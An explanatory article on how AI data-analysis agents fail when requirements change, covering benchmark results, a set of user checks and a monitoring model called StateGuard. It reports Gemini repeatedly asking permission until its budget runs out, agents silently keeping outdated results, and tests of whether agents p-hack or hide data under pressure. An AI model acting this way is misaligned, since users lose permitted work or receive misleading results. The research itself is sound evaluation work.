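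A direct test would give an agent the old label file and the 60-day request in matched runs, with and without a passing check on the labels. If the agent recomputed the labels less often when the check was present, the check would be the likely reason.

### Running out of budget

IDA-Bench set tight limits on agents, allowing at most 30 exchanges, five code runs per user message, 4,096 tokens per reply, and 200 seconds per piece of code.

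In a sales-forecasting task, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a plan for splitting the data and asked for permission. The user said yes, but Gemini kept describing nearly the same plan and asking again until it reached the limit on exchanges. Li and colleagues call this over-cautious, but the standing instructions had told every agent to get explicit confirmation before any consequential action that would update the dataset. Gemini applied this rule too often, while Claude 3.7 mostly worked without asking.

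The models that stuck to early answers didn't run out of exchanges. DeepSeek-R1 used about 7 of its 30 on average, and Claude 3.7 used about 5. The 4,096-token limit on replies is harder to rule out as a cause. If a model's private reasoning counted towards that limit, it could have left little room for code, which might partly explain why o3 ran only about one piece of code per task. In Huang and colleagues' follow-up with newer software agents, allowing more than four million tokens made almost no difference, so a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the main reason that current agents keep outdated work.

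### When the agent should object

So far, the user has been right to want the change. Suppose instead that the shop's owner has promised investors a churn rate below 25%. After seeing a rate of 30%, the owner asks the agent to define churn using 120 days instead of 90, which lowers the rate to 22%, and to leave the 90-day figure out of the report.

The owner chose the 120-day definition because of its result and wants to hide that from readers, which is a problem even though the definition may be reasonable for a shop whose customers buy a few times a year. Researchers call a similar practice p-hacking, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes as trying one reasonable analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result, and reporting only that one. If there is no real effect and each analysis has a 5% chance of a false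 positive, ten independent analyses have a 40% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real alternatives overlap, so the chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

An agent can't infer bad faith just because a request comes after the results. The change from 90 days to 60 also came after the first report, but it made the shop look worse.

A reasoned objection gives the user a reason to reconsider and makes clear what the agent has done. In the 120-day case, the agent could write:

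> I can calculate churn over 120 days. But you have already seen a 90-day rate of 30%, and a report with only the lower figure could mislead investors. I suggest giving both rates and explaining why the definition changed. I haven't changed any files yet.

If the owner agrees to show both rates, the agent should make the whole revision, including the labels and the model. If it keeps using the 90-day labels after that, it has failed to revise, however good its objection was. An agent that distrusts the owner and keeps using 90 days without saying so has also failed, because the owner can't answer an objection that the agent never made.

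A biologist might reasonably suspect data that contradicted a well-known fact. But in Zhang and Li's results, most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so they gave the user nothing to investigate. When asked separately whether the data fully supported their answer, agents said yes in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the new data. Asking this question therefore seems worthwhile, though it won't catch every case.

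*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's skill in choosing methods from the analyst's resistance to pressure for a particular result. Claude 3.7's rejection of SVD was honest but mistaken, a failure of skill. The user could have corrected it by asking how many components Claude had used.

### How agents respond to pressure for a result

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested whether agents would search for a convenient result when asked. Claude Code and Codex examined whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In one version of the task, the researchers told the agents to try several defensible analyses and choose the result that best matched the hypothesis.

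The estimates hardly changed. The share that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, and both differences could easily be due to chance. But Claude Code changed how it reached its verdict and wrote less explicit plans beforehand. A user who checked only its calculations would have missed these changes.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) similarly instructed agents to choose the analysis closest to a published result. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.1% for Claude Code and from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. These gains are less reassuring than they look because the published result was also the correct answer. An agent that knew or could guess the published number would also have scored better by searching for an analysis that matched it.

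*Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that agents show some caution about p-hacking, but that users can't treat this caution as a statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent on many smaller samples of the data to estimate how often it picks an analysis because the result looks good, then correcting the final statistics for that selection. This takes more work than asking the agent whether it was selective, but it doesn't depend on the agent answering honestly.

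Other tests put the agent under social pressure. In *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), senior colleagues repeatedly tell the agent to drop three samples from a study, and in the last message they say that objecting is "not your role here". The possible responses include removing the samples, keeping them, removing them with a note about who decided, and marking them without removing them, which is more informative than recording only whether the agent obeyed.

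*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a supervisor who orders the agent to alter a result to fit a hypothesis. In one request from *SciIntBench* (2026), a researcher wants to report a study's results only through day 14 and hide the data from days 15 to 60. SciIntBench includes both open and indirect requests for the same kind of misconduct, because an agent might reject "hide the data" but accept a request to focus on short-term effects.

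An agent that refused every change would do well on these tests, because the agent should resist in all of them. To check whether an agent can tell changes it should make from changes it should resist, a tester could send the 120-day request in two matched runs, asking the agent to report both rates in one and to conceal the old rate in the other. A good agent would make the change in the first run and object in the second.

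### How often agents refuse openly

None of these studies reports how often agents openly refuse legitimate changes to a data analysis. Li and colleagues didn't count refusals in IDA-Bench, and they gave agents standing instructions to avoid "subjective recommendations or comments", which may have discouraged objections. Krishnan, one of Ríos-García's co-authors, told Science News that an AI agent "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear. But his team measured whether agents ignored evidence, which an agent can do without saying that it won't change its plan.

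To measure the rate, researchers would need to read the agent's messages as well as its files, and separately count cases where the agent objected but still made the change. In the software study of outdated instruction files, both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs that included the added sentence, so agents can be open about a disagreement under at least some instructions.

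## When a revision breaks work that was still valid

An agent can also make the requested change correctly but damage something else. Suppose the shop's agent switches to 60 days but, while moving the cut-off date, rewrites the script that prepares the features. The new script reads the raw orders instead of the cleaned ones, so an order for 500 Swedish kronor, worth about €45, now counts as €500, and the model trains on wrong order values. The churn rate is still 42% because it depends only on dates, so a user who checks it against the order table will not find the error.

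Programmers look for regressions like this by rerunning old tests after every change. In FeatureLoop, for example, 11.4% of the requirements that agents had already met failed when retested. SWE-Shift also checks whether valid work survives. Other studies follow agents through longer sequences of changes, again mostly in software.

### Two scores for the same rounds

In May 2026, *EvoCode-Bench* reported results for 13 agents on its 26 tasks, which contain 227 rounds of requests in total. After each round, a test program checks the new request and every earlier requirement that is still active. When a request replaces earlier behaviour, the tests change to match.

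For the first score, MT@4, each agent makes four attempts at a task. In each attempt, the agent builds on its own work in one continuous session. The attempt ends at the first failed round, and the remaining rounds count as failures. The agent gets credit for a round if any attempt passes it. For the second score, SR, the test program completes the earlier rounds with a reference solution, and the agent has one attempt at the next round.

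| Agent | Building on its own work (MT@4) | Starting from correct code (SR) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.0 | 78.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.9 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.6 | 44.1 |

Twelve of the 13 agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they started from correct code. (The exception was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scored 17.3 on its own work and 7.9 from correct code.)

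It is tempting to read this gap as the damage that agents do to their own code, but the scoring could produce much of it. Imagine an agent that has a 75% chance of passing any round, no matter whose code it starts from. Its second score would be 75. In a task with nine rounds, however, a single attempt would earn only 31% of the credit on average, because the first failure also costs the agent every later round:

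(0.75 + 0.75² + … + 0.75⁹) / 9 = 0.31

Four attempts would raise this to 65% if they failed independently, but wouldn't help if they all failed in the same place. So this agent would show a gap of 10 to 44 points without having damaged anything.

*EvoCode-Bench* also reports that agents could solve 57% of the rounds that failed in continuous sessions if they started from correct code. These failures seem to include rounds the agents never reached. The count rises from 886 in round 1 to 2,931 in round 7, even though each attempt stops at its first failure.

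### Corrections and conflicts

In the first three rounds of a task, agents passed 43% of extensions, 32% of corrections and 25% of conflicts. Part of this difference probably comes from round 1, which every attempt reaches and which usually counts as an extension. In rounds 4 to 6, all three rates were about 24%.

A language model labelled each failure with its main cause, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Regressions accounted for 2.4% of failures on extensions, 11.2% on corrections and 6.4% on conflicts. Another 14.9% of failures on conflicts came from agents leaving the replaced behaviour in place.

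This is useful because it counts both errors in the same runs. Outdated behaviour was more than twice as common as regressions after a conflict. But the percentages could come from a sample of only 47 failures, with 7 cases of outdated behaviour and 3 regressions, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

"Missed requirement" was by far the most common label, even on conflicts (72%), and it probably includes some failures to revise. The label for outdated behaviour applies only when a request explicitly replaces something, so if a user corrects a formula and the agent keeps the old one, the failure would probably count as a missed requirement.

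Four of the tasks are in data engineering. *EvoCode-Bench* gives no separate scores for them, but describes one of the tasks in detail. Over 15 rounds, the agent builds a command-line program, `dpipe`, that reads, checks and transforms tables. The program must produce exactly the same output every time it runs on the same data.

The program originally saved SHA-256 checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, in separate files. In round 5, the user asks it to store BLAKE2b checksums in a central list instead. In round 15, the user asks for SHA-256 again, but only for the rows of saved snapshots. An agent that switched everything back to SHA-256 would appear to follow the latest message while undoing the round 5 change. Similarly, if the user asked for a 90-day rate in one chart, the shop's agent could mistakenly change the whole report back to 90 days.

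### Which requests do the most damage

In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) sent models the same eight requests for each of 542 short Python exercises. The first request asked for a function, and the other seven asked for changes to it. After each reply, the researchers reran the exercise's original tests. The models are fairly old, and they worked in a chat without tools, returning the whole program every time.

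The table gives the average percentage of original tests that each model's program passed, for five of the six models.

| Request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | DS-R1-Distill-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the function | 90.2 | 87.6 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 76.1 |
| 2. Reject invalid inputs | 79.9 | 81.3 | 62.8 | 71.3 | 63.0 |
| 3. Accept numbers written as text | 75.9 | 80.4 | 49.5 | 24.7 | 49.5 |
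| 4. Store results for reuse | 75.1 | 78.4 | 59.3 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| 5. Add a feature | 75.1 | 78.5 | 63.8 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| 6. Turn the function into a class | 74.9 | 78.5 | 66.5 | 56.8 | 47.4 |
| 7. Add logging and usage counts | 74.8 | 78.3 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 47.7 |
| 8. Make it faster | 72.4 | 75.8 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 31.6 |

Five of the six models had their largest loss at request 2 or 3. Llama's largest loss, 16 points, came when it had to make the code faster. Because the requests always came in the same order, it is unclear whether rules about inputs are especially risky or whether the first few changes to any program cause the largest losses.

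Ma and colleagues conclude that later turns rarely restore lost behaviour. This is true of GPT-4o and Llama, but Qwen3 regained 17 of the 23 points it had lost by request 3, and DS-R1-Distill regained 32 of 53, before both declined again. Formatting may also explain part of DS-R1-Distill's drop at request 3. Its average program grew from 47 to 175 lines in that turn, and the test program treated the entire reply as code if it found no marked code block.

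The researchers also examined 384 failures by hand. In 29% of them, a new check rejected inputs that were still valid, and in 27%, new logic contradicted the old logic. In another 21%, the model lost track of an earlier requirement or its details. So the models more often failed to fit the new code to the old than lost track of what the user had said.

The problem with input checks could easily occur in data analysis. If the shop's user asks the agent to remove invalid orders, the agent might require every amount to be positive and so delete all the refunds. The pipeline would still run, but on fewer rows.

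### Longer sequences

Each request in that study changes a short program. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 98 much larger tasks based on the release histories of seven open-source projects. The original developers changed an average of 27 files per task. Agents either worked through a project's tasks in sequence, building on their own code, or started each task separately from correct code. Agents could continue after a failure, so comparing the two setups avoids the scoring problem in *EvoCode-Bench*.

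Deng and colleagues score new features separately from damage to old ones. In the formulas below, "fixed" is the number of new tests that the agent's code passes, and "broken" is the number of old tests that it causes to fail.

recall = fixed / new tests the code should pass

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Agents scored over 80% on the separate tasks, but when they did the tasks in sequence, the best score was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library widely used in data analysis, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. In the sequences, cumulative recall rose almost steadily, while cumulative precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents could still add features but could not stop regressions from building up.

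Precision can be low even when most of a project still works. The average task has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones has a precision of 51%, even though 99.7% of the old tests still pass. One early mistake can also cause failures in dozens of later tasks.

Agents did worst when they repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran tests. This is only an association, since harder tasks could lead to more repeated edits.

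### What an agent inherits from itself

Agents could do worse on their own code than on developers' code because it contains unfixed failures or because it is badly organized. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separate these explanations. They took 100 sequences of three changes from real Python projects and had agents make each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own. Every change began in a new session, so the agent inherited the code but not the earlier conversation.

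Five agent systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs. The last two columns show how often the agent completed the new task and also passed all earlier tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code (%) | From its own code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 |

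When the agent's own code passed the earlier tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. Almost all the disadvantage of starting from the agent's code came from cases where it already failed some of those tests.

The 1.9% partly reflects how the researchers define success. To succeed in those cases, the agent had to repair old failures that nobody had mentioned, and it could not see the tests that checked for them. But the old failures also got in the way of new work. On the new task alone, agents' success rate was 7.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own failing code than when they started from the developers' code.

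Most of these old failures were probably not regressions. In the sequences where agents built on their own work, they completed only about 43% of the first changes, so the next change often started from code that had never met the first request.

In one example, an agent worked on `python_unidiff`, a library that reads records of the differences between two files. The agent's first task was to let the library read such a record from text. Its code removed the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and it failed the tests. The next task was to accept text in another part of the library. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

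`parse_crontab` is a library that works out when a scheduled job will next run. The agent's first task was to make it work in Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined a replacement once for the whole file, along with a list of accepted number types. The agent changed only the function that its task required, and its version passed the tests for that change and the next one.

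Later code from the project's history used those names elsewhere in the file. In the third task, the agent had to make the code accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, and 8 of 10 tests failed because the names didn't exist. The same agent passed when it started from the developers' code.

The agent could hardly have predicted this, because the developers had written the later code to fit their own version. But a similar failure could happen in the shop. Suppose the agent writes "60" directly into the report's query and leaves the shared `churn_days` setting at 90. The first report is correct. A month later, the user asks for churn by country, and the new query reads the setting and uses the old 90 days.

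### What carries over to data pipelines

That query would fail silently, whereas the missing names in `parse_crontab` caused an error. The projects Deng and colleagues used also have thousands of old tests, while an analysis that an agent wrote last week may have none.

DAComp showed that errors spread from step to step in data pipelines too. Pan and colleagues found that unfinished work is a bad starting point for the next change, and this should also be true of data pipelines. The shop's user should therefore check that the 60-day revision is complete before asking for churn by country.

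The percentages are much less likely to apply to data analysis. A churn pipeline is far smaller than scikit-learn, and the agent can rebuild most of it from the original orders in a few minutes. Old tests are also a less reliable guide to whether a revision broke valid work. Adding a feature to a library usually leaves the correct results of old tests unchanged, but changing a definition near the start of a pipeline should change many of the numbers after it.

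### Preserving old work and replacing it

An instruction that prevents one error can encourage another. If the user says "change as little as possible," the agent may update the labels but leave the features' cut-off date unchanged. If the user says "rewrite the pipeline for 60 days," the agent is more likely to move the date, but it could also introduce an error in the currency conversion.

In the bug-fix experiment described earlier, telling agents to leave working code alone also made them leave some faulty code alone.

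Automatic protection for old behaviour carries a similar risk. Ma and colleagues reran the original tests after every reply. If a program passed fewer tests than the previous one, they gave the model the last fully working version and one chance to try the request again. With this method, fewer tasks ended worse than they began. The share fell from 43% to 12.5% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 73% to 55% with Llama.

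This method works only if the old behaviour is still required, as it was throughout the study. In the shop, the correct 60-day report would fail a test that checks for a churn rate of 30%, and the agent would go back to the 90-day version. The tests also barely measure whether the model did what the user asked. A model that ignored requests 2 to 5 and kept returning its first program would have lost no points on them.

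The evidence that rewriting causes regressions is weaker. The models in this study rewrote the whole program every time, yet only 3 of the 384 failures came from silently leaving out code that was still needed. In another 38, the program had become too long or complicated for the model, which made syntax errors or stopped before the end. However, these were short exercises, and a pipeline has much more code that an agent could leave out.

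Repeating the current requirements might reduce both errors, because it reminds the agent what to change and what to keep. Ma and colleagues also tested adding a summary of earlier requests before each new one. Llama's final score rose by 4 points. DeepSeek-V3's rose by about as much, but the summary may have made little difference, because the model's first program in that run, written before any summary, also scored nearly 4 points higher. In *EvoCode-Bench*, agents averaged 50 on tasks where the project kept its requirements in a file, compared with about 21 on other tasks. Only four tasks used such a file, and they may have been easier.

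None of these four studies varied whether agents were told to preserve or rewrite code and measured both errors, breaking valid work and failing to make required changes. Combining the two errors in one score can also hide the trade-off between them. Under the formulas in *SWE-Milestone*, an agent that does nothing scores 0 because it has perfect precision but zero recall, while an agent that passes all 17 new tests and breaks 17 old ones scores 68%.

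A better test would send the shop's 60-day request from the same saved state with different instructions, then count each error separately. These results are invented:

| Instruction | Runs that left something outdated | Runs that broke valid work | Fully correct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Change as little as possible" | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| "Rewrite the pipeline" | 5 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 65 of 100 |

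Runs succeed equally often under the two instructions, but the user has to check for different errors with each. The tester could then add a third set with the full change notice to see whether it reduces both kinds of error.

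## Checking a revised analysis for outdated results

The shop's user now has a revised report that opens with "Churned customers (no purchase in 60 days): 30%". The user doesn't know that the labels came from an old file, and the agent's message mentions only the new definition. Six checks, done in order, would expose the fault. The user needs the order table and the agent's code to do them, but doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

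These checks follow from how a pipeline works. Researchers use several of them when building benchmarks, but there is little direct evidence on how well the checks work for ordinary users.

### Clearing out the old results

The first check is to list everything that depends on the changed requirement. In the shop's code, the `churn_days` setting determines the labels and the cut-off date for features, which in turn affect the features, the model, its accuracy score and the report. Searching the files for "90" would miss the label file, which contains only zeros and ones, and could miss the cut-off, which may appear in the code as "1 April".

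The list should include saved files as well as code, so the user can check when the agent last saved each one. A label file last saved before the user asked for 60 days almost certainly holds 90-day labels. This check takes a minute and would catch the fault, unless the agent had copied the old labels into a new file with a new date.

Next, the user removes the saved outputs on the list, preferably by moving them to another folder rather than deleting them, because the later comparisons need them. Removing the label file would fix the shop's analysis at the next run, but the user wouldn't learn from this that the revised report was wrong.

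The third step is to rerun the whole pipeline from the raw orders in a fresh session. The user needs both this step and the previous one, because if the label file is still there, a fresh session will load it and the result will be 30% again. If the file is gone but the old session is still running, later code may use the `labels` variable still in memory.

The rerun should use the same copy of the orders, ending on 30 June, and the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training a model. Otherwise the results could differ for reasons unrelated to the revision. Liao and colleagues write that DAComp's scoring program also rebuilds the agent's entire pipeline from a clean state before it compares any tables.

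### Comparing the versions

The user now has the original 90-day analysis, the agent's revision and the clean rerun. The churn rate is 30% in the revision and 42% in the rerun. Both used the same code and the same orders, so the revision must have used something left over from earlier work.

Comparing the original labels with those from the rerun, customer by customer, shows whether the new result makes sense.

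| | Churned at 60 days | Not churned at 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Churned at 90 days | 300 | 0 |
| Not churned at 90 days | 120 | 580 |

No customer can move from churned to not churned, because anyone who has bought nothing for 90 days has also bought nothing for 60. The 120 customers who move the other way should match a separate count of customers whose last order fell between 2 April and 1 May. If the analysis still used the old label file, no customer would move in either direction. If it had the bug that counts back from today's date, 170 customers would move to churned instead of 120. There would still be no customers moving from churned to not churned, so only the separate count would reveal that error.

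The fifth check confirms that outputs the change shouldn't affect are identical. For the shop, these are the cleaned orders and the amounts in euros. Comparing the files directly can give false alarms, because databases often return the same rows in a different order. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem when they prepared training data for their own system:

fingerprint = SHA-256(all rows, in a standard format and sorted)

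Two tables with the same rows have the same fingerprint, whatever the order of the rows.

This check would miss the old label file, because the labels aren't supposed to stay the same. It would also miss the currency error described earlier, where a rewritten script built the features from uncleaned orders. The cleaned table would still be correct, but the script would no longer use it.

One extra run would catch both faults. The user sets `churn_days` back to 90 in the new code, leaves the files from the clean rerun in place, and runs everything again. The labels and features should match the original analysis, but in the shop's case neither would. The script would load the saved 60-day labels, so the rate would stay at 42%, and the features would contain 500 kronor as €500. The label mismatch also shows that the script still needs fixing, or it will load outdated labels the next time the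 definition changes. Putting the number of days in the file's name, as in `labels_60.csv`, would be enough to fix it.

### Tracing each number

Finally, the user matches every number in the report to the code that produced it, then traces that code's inputs back to the raw orders. The 30% is correctly calculated as the average of the label column, but the column came from a file that no code in the latest run created. A user who checks only the calculation will miss this fault.

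Mismatches between a report and the work behind it seem to be common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) analyzes 540 judgments of papers written by AI research agents. Numbers failed a traceability check 38% of the time, and the paper's account of the method failed to match the code 52% of the time. The rate of method mismatches ranged from 0% for the best agent to 84% for the worst. Values typed directly into the code to fake a result turned up in only 1% of checks, so most of the problems were careless rather than obviously dishonest. These verdicts come from the benchmark's own judge and may include its mistakes.

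| Check | Old label file | Features from uncleaned orders |
|---|---|---|
| List dependencies and look at file dates | catches it, unless the agent saved the file again | misses it |
| Remove saved outputs | repairs it without revealing it | no effect |
| Rerun in a fresh session | misses it if the file is still there | repeats the error |
| Compare old and new results | catches it | probably misses it, because the features should change anyway |
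| Confirm that unaffected outputs are identical | misses it | misses it |
| Run the new code at 90 days | catches it, if the saved files stay in place | catches it |
| Trace each number to the raw orders | catches it | catches it, if the user also traces the accuracy score |

A company can test its checks by deliberately putting the old label file back. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) evaluates automated auditing of scientific data in the same way, by adding known faults and recording which ones the auditor finds.

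### Why a clean run is weak evidence

Code that runs without errors and tables with the right columns are weak evidence that the numbers are right. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests data agents on large company workflows, including building dashboards. Of the data sources that passed its structure check, 66.9% scored zero on their values.

One of its tasks resembles the churn analysis. A marketing dashboard compares the results of discount offers for members and non-members. A member whose card is declined loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays on record for weeks. In 24 of the failing runs, the agent used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and in seven of those every other figure was right to within a few dollars. In the three runs that passed, the agent reconstructed membership from the billing history and compared the result with orders where a member benefit had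 been applied, which exposed an error that rerunning the same code could not have found.

Chen and Arifuzzaman study mistakes like this in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*. Their benchmark, DiscRun-Bench, has ten groups of data-preparation tasks in 33 versions, each with hidden problems in the data. It gives separate scores for whether the agent's data are correct and whether the agent warned the user about the problems. None of the tasks involves a changed requirement, but they test whether agents notice that one of their assumptions is wrong.

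In one example, a file gives a comma-separated list of all the companies in a stock index on each date. An agent that expects one company per row may take only the first name from each list. It would then produce a normal-looking table of monthly returns for a single company instead of the whole index.

Whether agents noticed a problem depended heavily on its type. Together, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned units that needed converting in 37 of 38 cases. But when the documentation described a different format from the one in the file, they mentioned it in only 1 of 37. The shop's label file has a similar problem if the project's notes describe it as a 60-day file.

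Chen and Arifuzzaman used a harness that prompted Haiku to write a short plan first and check its answer at the end. The share of problems it mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and its average score from 0.71 to 0.90. The scoring relied on keywords in the agent's answers, and two weaker models didn't benefit, so the result may not apply widely. Still, it suggests that asking an agent to state its assumptions before a revision can help.

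### Why a good score can be a warning

A model's accuracy is even less reassuring when there is leakage. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a public customer-churn dataset, defines leakage as accidentally training a model on information that wouldn't be available when the model is in use. It cites a survey that found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* identifies leakage as a widespread reason published results can't be reproduced.

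The shop's faulty revision has leakage because its features and its old labels both cover the period from 2 April to 1 May.

We can estimate how much this would improve the model's score. A common measure is AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen churned customer a higher risk than a randomly chosen customer who stayed. Suppose that it would be 0.70 without leakage. At least 120 of the 700 customers who stayed, or 17%, have an order in the overlap, and a model that learns what such an order means will rank all of these customers correctly. If the rest of the ranking doesn't change, then

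new AUC = 0.17 + (0.83 × 0.70) = 0.75

So the faulty revision would appear to improve the model by 5 points.

Other kinds of leakage often have smaller effects. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) added five kinds to eight datasets and measured the change in AUC. The largest increase, 2.4 points, came from replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated with the test data included. At the shop, this would mean replacing each country with its churn rate before setting aside the test customers. Using the test data to choose features added 1.9 points, and having copies of the same records in the training and test data added 1.5. The estimates are rough because there were so few datasets, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest runs from 0.6 to 4.9. Gains of this size are easy to mistake for a real improvement, so a user can't count on a suspiciously high score to reveal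 leakage.

It is better to check dates than scores. In the clinical tasks of *LeakBench* (2026), every prediction has a set time and the benchmark records when each feature becomes available, so the test program can find features that became available after the prediction time without measuring accuracy. It also reports six checks separately, because a combined score would give agents another number to optimize. Clinical experts haven't yet independently validated the benchmark's records.

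At the shop, the user has to work out from the labels which period they describe. The `churn_days` setting implies that the period starts on 2 May, so features up to 1 May look fine. The user can detect both the leakage and the old labels by checking the most recent purchase by any customer labelled "churned", which would be on or before 1 April, whereas it should be close to 1 May.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes a different kind of test, which makes reasonable changes to an analysis to see whether the agent can tell a real pattern from noise. At the shop, a simple version would shuffle the churn labels among the customers and retrain the model. If the model still predicted churn well, something would be wrong with how the agent measures accuracy. Shuffling wouldn't expose the overlapping orders, though, because it also breaks the connection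 between those orders and the labels.

### How StateGuard tracks outdated work

Doing all these checks after every request would take a long time. StateGuard, which Liao and colleagues published in September 2026, automates part of the work during the analysis. It adds a second model, the manager, which monitors the agent but does none of the analysis itself.

For each request, the manager records a "state" with five parts: the question, the constraints, the variables and their versions, the conclusions, and links to earlier states. A link can show that the new state continues, branches off from, combines or invalidates earlier work. After the switch to 60 days, the manager should record the new definition as a constraint and add an "invalidate" link to the 90-day state. The old state stays on record, which would help if the user wanted to return to it.

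When the agent finishes a request, the manager compares the new state with the evidence. It can confirm that code ran, examine the code, look up an earlier state or run a small test program on the data. Some constraints have their own test programs. For example, a test for the shop could count the customers with no purchase since 1 May and fail if the labels didn't match that count.

If the manager finds a specific inconsistency, it sends the agent a hint that names the affected variable and explains the problem but doesn't give the solution. If that fails, the harness can also remove the faulty variables from the session before the agent tries again. After repeated failures, the harness can restore an earlier valid state. Training penalized the manager more for an unnecessary repair than for a missed one, so it intervenes cautiously.

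In one of Liao and colleagues' examples, the user changes the cost of goods in a financial model to 0.62. An ordinary agent keeps using results based on the old cost, so the final rate of return is wrong. With StateGuard, the manager marks the earlier state as invalid and prompts the agent to recalculate the results that depend on it.

The saved label file might be harder to deal with, because removing `labels` from the session leaves the file on disk, and the script would load it again. The manager would have to trace the problem to the file, and the agent would have to act on the manager's hint.

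### StateGuard's gains and costs

Liao and colleagues tested StateGuard on LongDS-Bench, a set of 68 long conversations about data. The baseline is the same agent in the same harness without StateGuard. The table shows the percentage of requests answered correctly, overall and for business, the subject closest to the shop's analysis.

| Agent's model | All, without manager | All, with manager | Business, without | Business, with |
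|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.1 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.5 | 54.1 | 14.6 | 33.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 44.4 | 11.4 | 28.2 |

The gains from StateGuard are between 7 and 10 percentage points, except for small models, which answered about 5% or less of requests correctly and improved by less than 3 points. In a matched comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 9.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.1). StateGuard therefore probably helps, but the benefit could be small.

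The harness may affect scores as much as the manager does. Xu and colleagues measured 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same benchmark, 12 points below Liao and colleagues' baseline for the same model.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from catching outdated work. Of the 1,863 hints that the manager sent during these conversations, 1,827 were reminders of relevant earlier results and only 36 pointed out errors. At most 7% of the links in the LongDS-Bench runs, or about 170, were "invalidate" links, although the conversations contain roughly 570 updates. Some updates may not make any earlier result outdated, but the manager often seems to have failed to mark the ones that did. StateGuard may help mostly by reminding the agent of earlier results.

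An experiment in which different managers all worked with DeepSeek V4 Pro supports the idea that the structure of these records matters, though less than training does.

| Manager | Requests answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 |
| Untrained, sees only recent steps and keeps no records | 40.8 |
| Untrained, writes whatever notes it likes | 43.2 |
| Untrained, follows StateGuard's instructions | 47.5 |
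| Fully trained StateGuard | 54.1 |

An untrained manager without structured records performed slightly worse than no manager, so a company that simply asked a second model to watch its agent might gain nothing.

The manager can also cause errors. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 350 answers changed from wrong to right and 140 from right to wrong. Some of those 140 changes were probably due to chance, but Liao and colleagues traced 73 of them to the manager. In one conversation about a survey, the manager accepted incorrect counts of job listings, and the agent later used them to calculate percentages. A wrong result can pass the manager's checks if it is consistent with everything else.

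Of 50 DAComp tasks that change an existing pipeline, 13 improved with StateGuard, 5 got worse and 32 stayed the same. The average cascading failure score rose only from 14.7 to 17.3.

The agent has to wait while the manager works, which adds roughly 40 minutes to a LongDS-Bench conversation of 33 requests (about 135 manager calls at 18 seconds each). The manager is a small model that a company can run on its own hardware, so its calls don't add to the bill for the main model. But it needs training first, for which Liao and colleagues used 3,000 example runs and eight high-end graphics processors.

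### Workflow harnesses

StateGuard concentrates on keeping track of earlier results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a broader view in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of harnesses that guide an agent through a whole analysis. They divide the work into five stages:

- perception, where the agent examines the data and what they mean
- planning
- execution
- verification, where it checks results along the way
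- repair

The agent can return to any stage as often as it needs to, whereas a traditional scheduling program runs a fixed series of steps written by a developer. After the switch to 60 days, such a program would rerun the shop's script and load the old labels every time. An agent in a workflow harness could notice during verification that the rate hadn't changed, return to perception to inspect the label file, and then repair the script.

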